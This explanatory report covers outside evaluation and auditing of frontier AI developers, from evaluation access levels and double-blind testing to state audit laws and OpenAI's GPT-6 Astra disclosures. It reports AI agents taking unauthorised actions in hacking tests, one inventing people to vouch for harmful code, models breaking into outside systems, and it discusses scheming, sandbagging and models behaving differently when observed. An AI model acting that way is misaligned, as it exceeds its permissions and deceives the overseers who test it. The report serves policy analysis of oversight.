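| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | Access began 7 days before launch | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 |
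| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

The EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". None of these evaluations lasted that long. The longest was METR's evaluation of GPT-5. METR received a first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release, and delivered preliminary results on 1 August.

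The word "most" allows for shorter tests, and a few days may be enough for a minor update, but Opus 4.6 was a new flagship. The UK institute had it for less than a sixth of the Code's period, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had it for one week. These cases may not be typical, because many developers have used outside testers without publishing how long the testers had.

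In three working days, a tester can run tests it has already built but has little time to investigate unexpected results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that in many earlier evaluations, testers treated models like chatbots, sending a question and reading the answer. Testing a model that acts on its own takes more work, because someone has to build the mock network, connect the tools and find out why an attempt failed. If Alder's model scores badly because a tool keeps crashing, a tester in a hurry may report that the model can't hack.

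Developers may also change a model after outside evaluators test it. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

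Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because, according to Anthropic's system card, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Declining was more useful to readers than a hurried assessment would have been, because they knew not to take Apollo's involvement as reassurance. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the explanation, though it released the model without the assessment.

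Developers have reasons to keep evaluations short. The final version of a model may be ready only a few weeks before launch, and every week of delay costs sales and gives competitors time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer evaluations take up the developer's staff. Building tests is slow, so a developer could avoid some of the delay by giving testers an early version to build them on, then letting them repeat the most important tests on the final version.

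### Proposals for deeper access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access because developers, testers and officials had no shared terms for what "appropriate" access meant.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
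| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A large rise in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Examine all the model's internal activity and train it further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The extra data can reveal abilities that are missing from the answers alone. Suppose Alder's model gets a question about a dangerous virus wrong. A black-box tester records a failure, but a grey-box tester may see that the model gave the right answer a 45% probability and would often have chosen it on another try.

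Deeper access also carries more risk. An outsider can use those probabilities to work out details of a model's design its developer wants to keep secret, and a version that doesn't refuse could help a dishonest tester carry out a real attack. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts to map which risks come with which kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything a visitor does and secure rooms for reading documents. They concede that developers may not have the staff to set these up.

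Charnock and colleagues believe that the three levels of access correspond to the EU Code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The levels describe access but don't oblige a developer to give any.

### Google's double-blind pilot

Outside testers need to keep their questions private, because a test is ruined once a developer has trained a model on them. Developers of closed models also don't want to hand over their files, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the resulting tension. Until recently, one side usually had to trust the other, relying on contracts and promises not to record the questions.

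In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither side had to reveal its secrets. According to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, its partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the privacy-software group OpenMined, the benchmark consortium MLCommons and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing. They tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's operator. In outline, a test of this kind works like this:

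1. The developer encrypts the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The tester encrypts its questions.
2. Both sides send their encrypted files to the enclave.
3. The enclave's hardware produces a signed proof of which program it is running. Each side checks that this is the program they agreed on.
4. Each side then releases the key to its own files, which only that program can use.
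5. The program puts the questions to the model, and only the output that both sides agreed to share leaves the enclave.

The pilot hid the testers' prompts from Google and Gemini's weights from the testers. Hiding the prompts makes it much harder for a developer to prepare a model for a particular test. It could also be especially useful to governments, whose questions about weapons may be secret.

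The method leaves most other choices to the developer. Google chose which model to offer, and Flash Lite is its line of small, cheap models, where a dangerous result is least likely. The proof shows which program ran in the enclave, but not that customers reach the same model with the same instructions and filters. Testers who can't inspect the weights have nearly black-box access, however secure the arrangement is. The enclave belonged to Google's cloud business, so the testers still had to trust the design of Google's system and the hardware beneath it.

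Secrecy also hurts the developer, which can't point out faults in questions it never sees. Fixed questions are easier to run this way than a long hacking exercise with many tools. Charnock and colleagues had noted in January that enclaves need to become more efficient for very large computations and that all parties have to be online at once.

### Whether developers act on the findings

Even a thorough evaluation does little good if the developer ignores it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of what companies had done about outsiders' findings. They drew 1,120 distinct findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

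Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. The researchers judged 179 findings to be a significant risk, using criteria they had set in advance. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the developer had made public and explicitly linked to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

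Suppose an outside tester finds a trick that defeats Alder's filters, and Alder repairs them the next day. The repair counts as a response if Alder's log mentions it and credits the tester, but not if Alder never announces it. The 86% therefore measures public accountability, and the share of problems that companies left unfixed could be much smaller. Companies sometimes have a fair security reason not to announce a repair.

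The study also covers academic work and tests of models already on sale, so its result isn't a failure rate for testing before release. Casper was also one of Charnock's co-authors and had already argued for deeper access. But a company could easily refute the main finding by publishing a list of what outsiders found and what it did about each problem.

Governments did not respond much more firmly. Casper and colleagues documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one involved binding action. They recommend formal duties to respond to findings and to let someone verify the fixes, like the duties that exist in food, drugs, transport and finance.

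### Anthropic and the UK institute

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved American organisations only. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

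Anthropic and the institute had worked together closely. Ticong (2026) writes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards to attack, and had changed its defences in response to their findings. The institute could still test Fable 5.1, which shares Mythos 5.1's weights and was available to the public. But Fable's extra safeguards would hide much of what the model can do, and any findings would come after launch.

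Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving the institute out. It wrote only that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners.

A likely explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the official reason was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

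The official's claim does not fit the earlier cases well. The institute had tested Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. US officials may have cleared Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

Other explanations are possible. Ticong reports that a few weeks before the launch, the institute had disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. One agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project by inventing people to vouch for it, but a human rejected the code. Investigators found no harm outside the test. Anthropic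 then paused some outside hacking evaluations and tightened its controls, which could have affected Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid another embarrassing report, although there is no evidence of this and it did let METR test the model.

Washington soon dropped the request, The Straits Times reported on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The same day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access. When Bloomberg asked him whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

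US government testing can replace some of the institute's work. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to US reviews before release, and US officials have more power over these companies than British officials do. But Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes British fears that the US government would become the only reviewer, when concern was growing about how little it had disclosed of its own AI security framework. A private review may protect American networks, but it gives customers and other governments nothing to compare with the developer's card.

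### What outside testers can expose

Outside testers are best at exposing omissions. If Alder's card has no results on biological weapons, a tester can supply them, but it usually can't discover a test that Alder ran and didn't disclose. For example, METR saw Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks from a list that Anthropic supplied.

Outside evaluators can expose a developer's selective emphasis if readers can see what the evaluators wrote. METR's account of Mythos 5.1 includes a result that Anthropic's summary left out. If Anthropic had paraphrased the findings and barred METR from publishing them, outsiders could not have compared the two accounts.

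When a threshold changes, an outside tester can help by publishing raw results, which readers can compare with both the old and new wording. But finding out whether Alder followed its own rules usually takes an audit of the company's records.

Delay is harder for outside evaluators to expose than omission or strategic framing. An evaluator with early access may learn of a danger weeks before the public does, but its agreement with the developer will often prohibit it from disclosing this before launch. If the developer provides the model late, the evaluator's findings will also be late.

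Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model unless it is already publicly available. A developer can choose a less demanding tester, provide a safer model or end access early, and a tester that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. A developer's own government can also prevent it from sharing a model, so the lack of a British test was only weak evidence about how dangerous Mythos 5.1 was.

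Readers could account for many of the limits on outside testing if each system card named the testers and gave the model version, the test dates, the safeguards that were on, and anything the testers requested but didn't get. California requires large developers to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but a developer could arguably comply without disclosing, for example, that the evaluators had three days to test the model.

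## Audits, penalties and whistleblowers

An audit is an independent check of whether a developer's claims are true and whether it followed its own rules. An auditor reads the test logs, the drafts of the system card and the minutes of the committee that approved the release, and questions the people involved. An outside tester can measure how well Alder's model hacks, but it takes an audit to find out how often Alder's staff had already measured this and what they told one another about the results.

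If Alder ran three hacking tests and published only the best result, the logs would show the auditor the other two.

Several disputes about real models depend on records like these. Google knows when it finished its hacking tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and which model Deep Think was running on in February 2026, and OpenAI knows how widely its staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor could probably establish each of these facts within days, without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

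Auditors rarely have time to read everything. If a developer made 200 test runs and concealed one, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have a 10% chance of finding it. If the developer concealed 20, the chance of finding at least one would be about 89%. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch repeated omissions than a single one, and it cannot catch either if the developer has deleted the logs.

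### What each level of audit can rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" according to how much an outsider can conclude from them. Its cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model through an API; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
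| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal data; samples of test logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; broken rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, processes and relevant internal messages | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
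| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; sites, at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

At the first level, the auditor mostly takes the company's word, so readers can expect an audit to expose selective publication only from the second level up. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought the third might become feasible in early 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily, and the fourth later that year.

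They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor could certify that Alder's public chatbot is well controlled while Alder's engineers use an unreleased model with more permissions and fewer safeguards. The OpenAI model that broke into the Medicare site was for internal use only, so an audit confined to OpenAI's products would have missed it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as is established practice in financial auditing. Milgrom's sceptical buyer draws the same kind of inference about a silent seller. The auditor is better placed than the buyer because it knows exactly which document it asked for and didn't get.

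Brundage works at AVERI, the auditing non-profit that took part in Google's double-blind pilot, and several co-authors work for organisations that might win auditing contracts. Their interest in a larger market for audits is a reason to be cautious about the recommendations, but the distinction between the levels is still useful.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that to do such harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and how people oversee it. DeepMind then used test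 results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) checked this argument with methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing each other. They then checked its definitions, made their own list of ways a model inside Google could cause severe harm, and went through the argument step by step, looking for reasons to doubt it. Finally, they wrote three counter-arguments. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of people defending their own work.

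DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its safety case, so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release the model or had written it purely as research.

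The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires expert stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, and nobody at either company needed to hide anything. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, but Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The two cases weaken DeepMind's premise by showing that ordinary oversight can fail badly once, but they don't show that Gemini could have exploited such a failure.

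The reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They did not publish these likelihood ratios as numbers, because the estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did badly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

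The review took about four person-months and raised serious doubts, but it wasn't a full audit. The reviewers worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. They could establish that DeepMind had published no detailed analysis of the hazards, but not whether it had one. They also praised the case as unusually explicit and acknowledged that criticism might discourage other companies from publishing theirs. METR, by contrast, read an unredacted Anthropic risk report, so it could check figures on the pace of research that were withheld from the public version.

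### What made auditors in Gujarat more truthful

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of having someone else choose and pay the auditor.

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for its dirtier factories. The regulator certified the auditors, no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

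The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
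- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the other plants. Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Under the new system, the rate was 80% lower, or about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad firms with good ones. The plants also reduced their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

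Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose them.

Pollution is much easier to audit than AI. Competent chemists who test the same pipe should get nearly the same reading, but two equally competent biologists might disagree in good faith about whether Claude Mythos 5 could replace a world-leading specialist. An auditor of a system card can still check many simpler facts, such as the number of test runs, their dates and the version tested, and a second team could repeat a fifth of those checks.

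Gujarat's plants knew when the auditors were coming and could clean up for the day, which made the surprise visits valuable. In an AI audit, the model itself may also react to its examiner. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments in which the non-profit Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the identity of the person asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI lab.

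### How the current schemes compare

Illinois will require yearly audits from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The auditor must judge whether the company has substantially complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work, although DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes these as audits of AI models. Judging compliance should include checking the company's public statements, since the Act forbids misleading ones.

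Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit terms in the Illinois Act. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor's report must describe and explain every material departure from the Act, recommend improvements and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

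New York doesn't require an audit. Its amended Act requires a developer's framework to cover the use of third parties, so the developer must describe any use it makes of them but needn't hire any. Latham & Watkins interpret both the New York and California laws this way, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says only Illinois requires an audit.

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls worked, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White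 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists those the companies then accepted. They are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first board review by the same day. The audit itself has no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on time and keep its promise even if the audit took years. The first board review could also take place before the auditor has found anything.

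| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois, from 2028 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool | The developer, but not according to the result | Presumably the developer |
| Who repeats the auditor's checks | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody, as far as the law firms report | Nobody, as far as the announcements show |
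| Who receives the findings | The regulator and the plant | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | A committee of the company's board |

Illinois addresses the most obvious conflict of interest by banning payment that depends on the audit's result. It also forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other. But the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, which gives auditors an incentive to go easy on the developer. The Gujarat experiment removed that incentive.

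The state could copy more of the experiment with few administrative changes. It will already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the Act, and it could collect auditors' pay in the same way and assign auditors at random. The shortage of auditors is a bigger obstacle. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand frontier models and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence. Random assignment would achieve much less than it did in Gujarat if there were only three firms to choose from and all of them hoped for other work from the same six developers.

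Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a closer arrangement in September 2026. Outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic, with about as much access as its own risk teams and a right to publish what they found. Anthropic could remove secret, privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove findings just because they were unwelcome. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents can be useless. He also feared that evaluators who shared an office and Friday drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticise them.

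The risk is real, although some evidence from Gujarat suggests that good incentives can counteract it. Someone other than Anthropic could choose, pay and regularly replace the evaluators. Chiodo's fear about redactions is harder to address unless another body can read the full report and confirm that Anthropic removed only what it was entitled to.

### Whether there is anything precise enough to audit

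Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, thinks the enthusiasm for audits is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to pass it. Cotra also thinks no company has made public claims that cover all the important questions. She wants outsiders to investigate those questions as scientists would and publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can judge the investigators as well as the companies.

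This objection is strong against a certificate that a model "will not escape control", but much weaker against an audit of what a system card reports. If Alder's card says "We ran this test three times, on the released version, before launch", that claim is precise and either true or false. Auditors can also make vague claims more precise by asking what their terms mean, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did with "severe harm".

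Cotra accepts that verification has a place and that companies must keep some things private, but disagrees with Brundage and colleagues, mostly about how far readers should have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence. Brundage and colleagues think many details should stay confidential, and would have an official body supervise the auditors, as one already does for auditors of American companies' accounts. Their approach suits tests related to weapons and hacking, where the details can help an attacker, while Cotra's suits research on whether a model deceives its developer, because other companies and scientists need the details to repeat the work.

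Another objection, based on the Midas Project's criticism of safety frameworks, is that an audit against weak rules proves little. If Alder promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards", it can hold a ten-minute discussion and an auditor will find that it kept its promise. An Illinois auditor would presumably examine the document that Anthropic wrote to satisfy the law, and the Midas Project considers that document much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy. Stricter auditing could make companies' promises weaker still, because a company that expects an audit has more reason to avoid committing to anything definite.

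Auditors can avoid some of this if they may look beyond the company's own rules. Brundage and colleagues want them to also compare the company with industry best practice. The Illinois auditor must assess internal controls in detail and can recommend ways to comply better, but the Act sets no danger threshold for the auditor to apply. An audit of a weak framework can still expose false statements and missing tests, but it can't make the framework good.

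### Fines and enforcement

Once auditors reported truthfully, Gujarat's plants had good reason to reduce pollution, because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. American AI developers face fines, which in California can reach $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

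These sums are small for these companies. A large developer by definition has revenue above $500 million, so California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If Alder earned $5 million a day from a new model, releasing it two weeks early, before the safety report was ready, would bring in $70 million. Even if Alder were certain to be fined the maximum, that would not change its decision.

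The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the limit would be $300 million. The grounds for a fine include giving the Commission incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, so a developer can be fined for an omission alone.

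American bans on misleading statements cover some failings in safety reports more clearly than others. A card that gives a hacking score without mentioning that staff had switched off half the model's tools could well be misleading. A late report breaks the publication rule, whatever it contains. A developer that loosens a threshold and announces it within 30 days has probably broken no rule. One that puts its worst result on page 79 has a good defence, because it did disclose the result.

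There has been little enforcement so far. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the California and Illinois laws, so a group such as the Midas Project can file a complaint but can't sue for penalties. No penalty appears to have followed its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

Private lawsuits may turn out to matter more. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a proposed class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit rests on a California law against unauthorised computer access, and also cites SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its model acted autonomously. Investors can also sue companies that sell shares to the public if a prospectus omits important facts. That may help explain why Anthropic disclosed in its share-sale filing, and not in a system card, that it had determined its AI research threshold was met.

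### What governments learn in private

Developers also send governments information that the public never sees. Besides the regular summaries of risks from internal use, the three states require reports of "critical safety incidents". Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but only 24 hours in all three states when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

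The definition of an incident is narrow. In Latham & Watkins' account of the Illinois Act, it covers:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- stolen or altered model files, or a loss of control over a model, where someone is hurt or killed;
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and OpenAI's account describes no deception of its staff. OpenAI's 83-day delay would therefore not have missed an Illinois deadline.

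California exempts incident reports and risk summaries from its public-records law. This lets a company be more candid about a weakness it hasn't yet fixed, and the state can still compare the private summary with the public card. If Alder told the state in March that its model had broken into seven networks, then published a card in April with no hacking results, an official could ask why, but outsiders couldn't because they wouldn't have seen the summary.

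In Illinois, the developer keeps the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but the copy it must send to the state's emergency agency and attorney general is redacted. Officials may therefore have to demand the full report before they can tell whether the developer removed trade secrets or embarrassing findings.

### What employees can reveal

If Alder ran a hacking test, disliked the result and never mentioned it in any document it shared outside the company, an employee is the person most likely to reveal it. The staff who ran the test already know it exists, while an auditor has to know what to ask for and an official sees only what the company files.

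A result becomes harder to conceal as more people know about it. If ten employees know and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 40%. With fifty employees, it is about 92%. These chances would be lower if people stayed silent because their colleagues did.

For some years the companies' own contracts made reporting riskier. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story. Within weeks, the open letter "A Right to Warn" asked companies to give up such agreements, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

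SB 53 grants part of this. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee, or use a contract or policy to silence one, for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois has similar rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger internal reporting duties among the features that set Illinois apart.

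The protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. At Alder that would include the person who ran the hacking test, but probably not a contractor who built the mock networks or a salesman who overheard the result. It covers reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, so an employee who goes to a newspaper can't rely on it. Reporting anonymously also does little to hide an employee's identity when only four people ran the test.

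Leaks to the press have nevertheless revealed information that no safety report contained. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. Duball's summary says that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster model testing, and that the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Outside testing of the model might not have revealed this.

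Leaks and complaints can also be biased, because the people who come forward may be angry, mistaken or aware of only part of the story. An auditor or attorney general with access to the records can check a specific allegation much faster than they could search the whole company for an unknown problem. Brundage and colleagues propose combining audits with whistleblowing. Staff would have protected channels at the higher assurance levels, and people who disclose hidden computing power would be rewarded. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of employees' reports.

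## A worked case: OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. None of its earlier models had reached that level. OpenAI warned the public of the possible rating four weeks before the launch and published a system card on launch day. In December, the UK AI Security Institute published a demanding test that supported the rating. But a watchdog alleges that OpenAI left out a risk assessment that California law required it to make public, and OpenAI's launch summary omitted one of the outside testers' most worrying findings.

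### The model and the dates

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the right model and reports its results under the name Astra. When OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, it added their results to the card the same day.

OpenAI published its first public warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August. It wrote that the night before, it had concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A second notice, *Path to Astra* (2026), followed on 1 September.

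| Date in 2026 | Days from launch | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | 28 before | OpenAI concludes that it can't rule out Critical |
| 7 August | 27 before | First notice: the definition of Critical, new safeguards, a promise of outside tests |
| 28 August | 6 before | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had held back |
| 1 September | 2 before | Second notice: Astra has reached Critical; some test results; limits on access |
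| 3 September | 0 | Release, with the system card and a short safety overview |
| 9 September | 6 after | Revised card: more caveats about the tests of Astra's behaviour |
| 22 September | 19 after | Corrected health scores; results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September | 26 after | New section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra |

Unusually, OpenAI gave the exact night of its finding, but not the date when its staff began using Astra. They must have started by 7 August, because OpenAI mentioned in its first notice that it was pausing internal work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It was also isolating its test environments, restricting Astra's network access, encrypting the model's files and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

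For most of the four weeks before launch, outsiders knew that OpenAI probably had a model with these abilities and meant to sell it, but they had no test scores or release date. A hospital could still bring forward its software updates, a browser maker could assign more people to find flaws, and a government could ask to test the model. The notice didn't help anyone repair a particular flaw, because OpenAI named none in it and reported those Astra found privately to the software's makers. Customers who wanted test results before deciding whether to adopt the model had two days with the second notice. OpenAI's warning was still far more useful than Google's about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came almost five weeks after people had started using the model.

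### Whether Astra had really reached Critical

OpenAI kept the same threshold for Critical as the launch approached, defining it in almost the same words in both notices and in the card. A model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

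The result that stood out in the second notice was a perfect score on ExploitBench. This benchmark tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the program that runs websites' code in Chrome, into working attacks. OpenAI warned in the card that the score might be too high, because Astra's training data could have included information about the flaws. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

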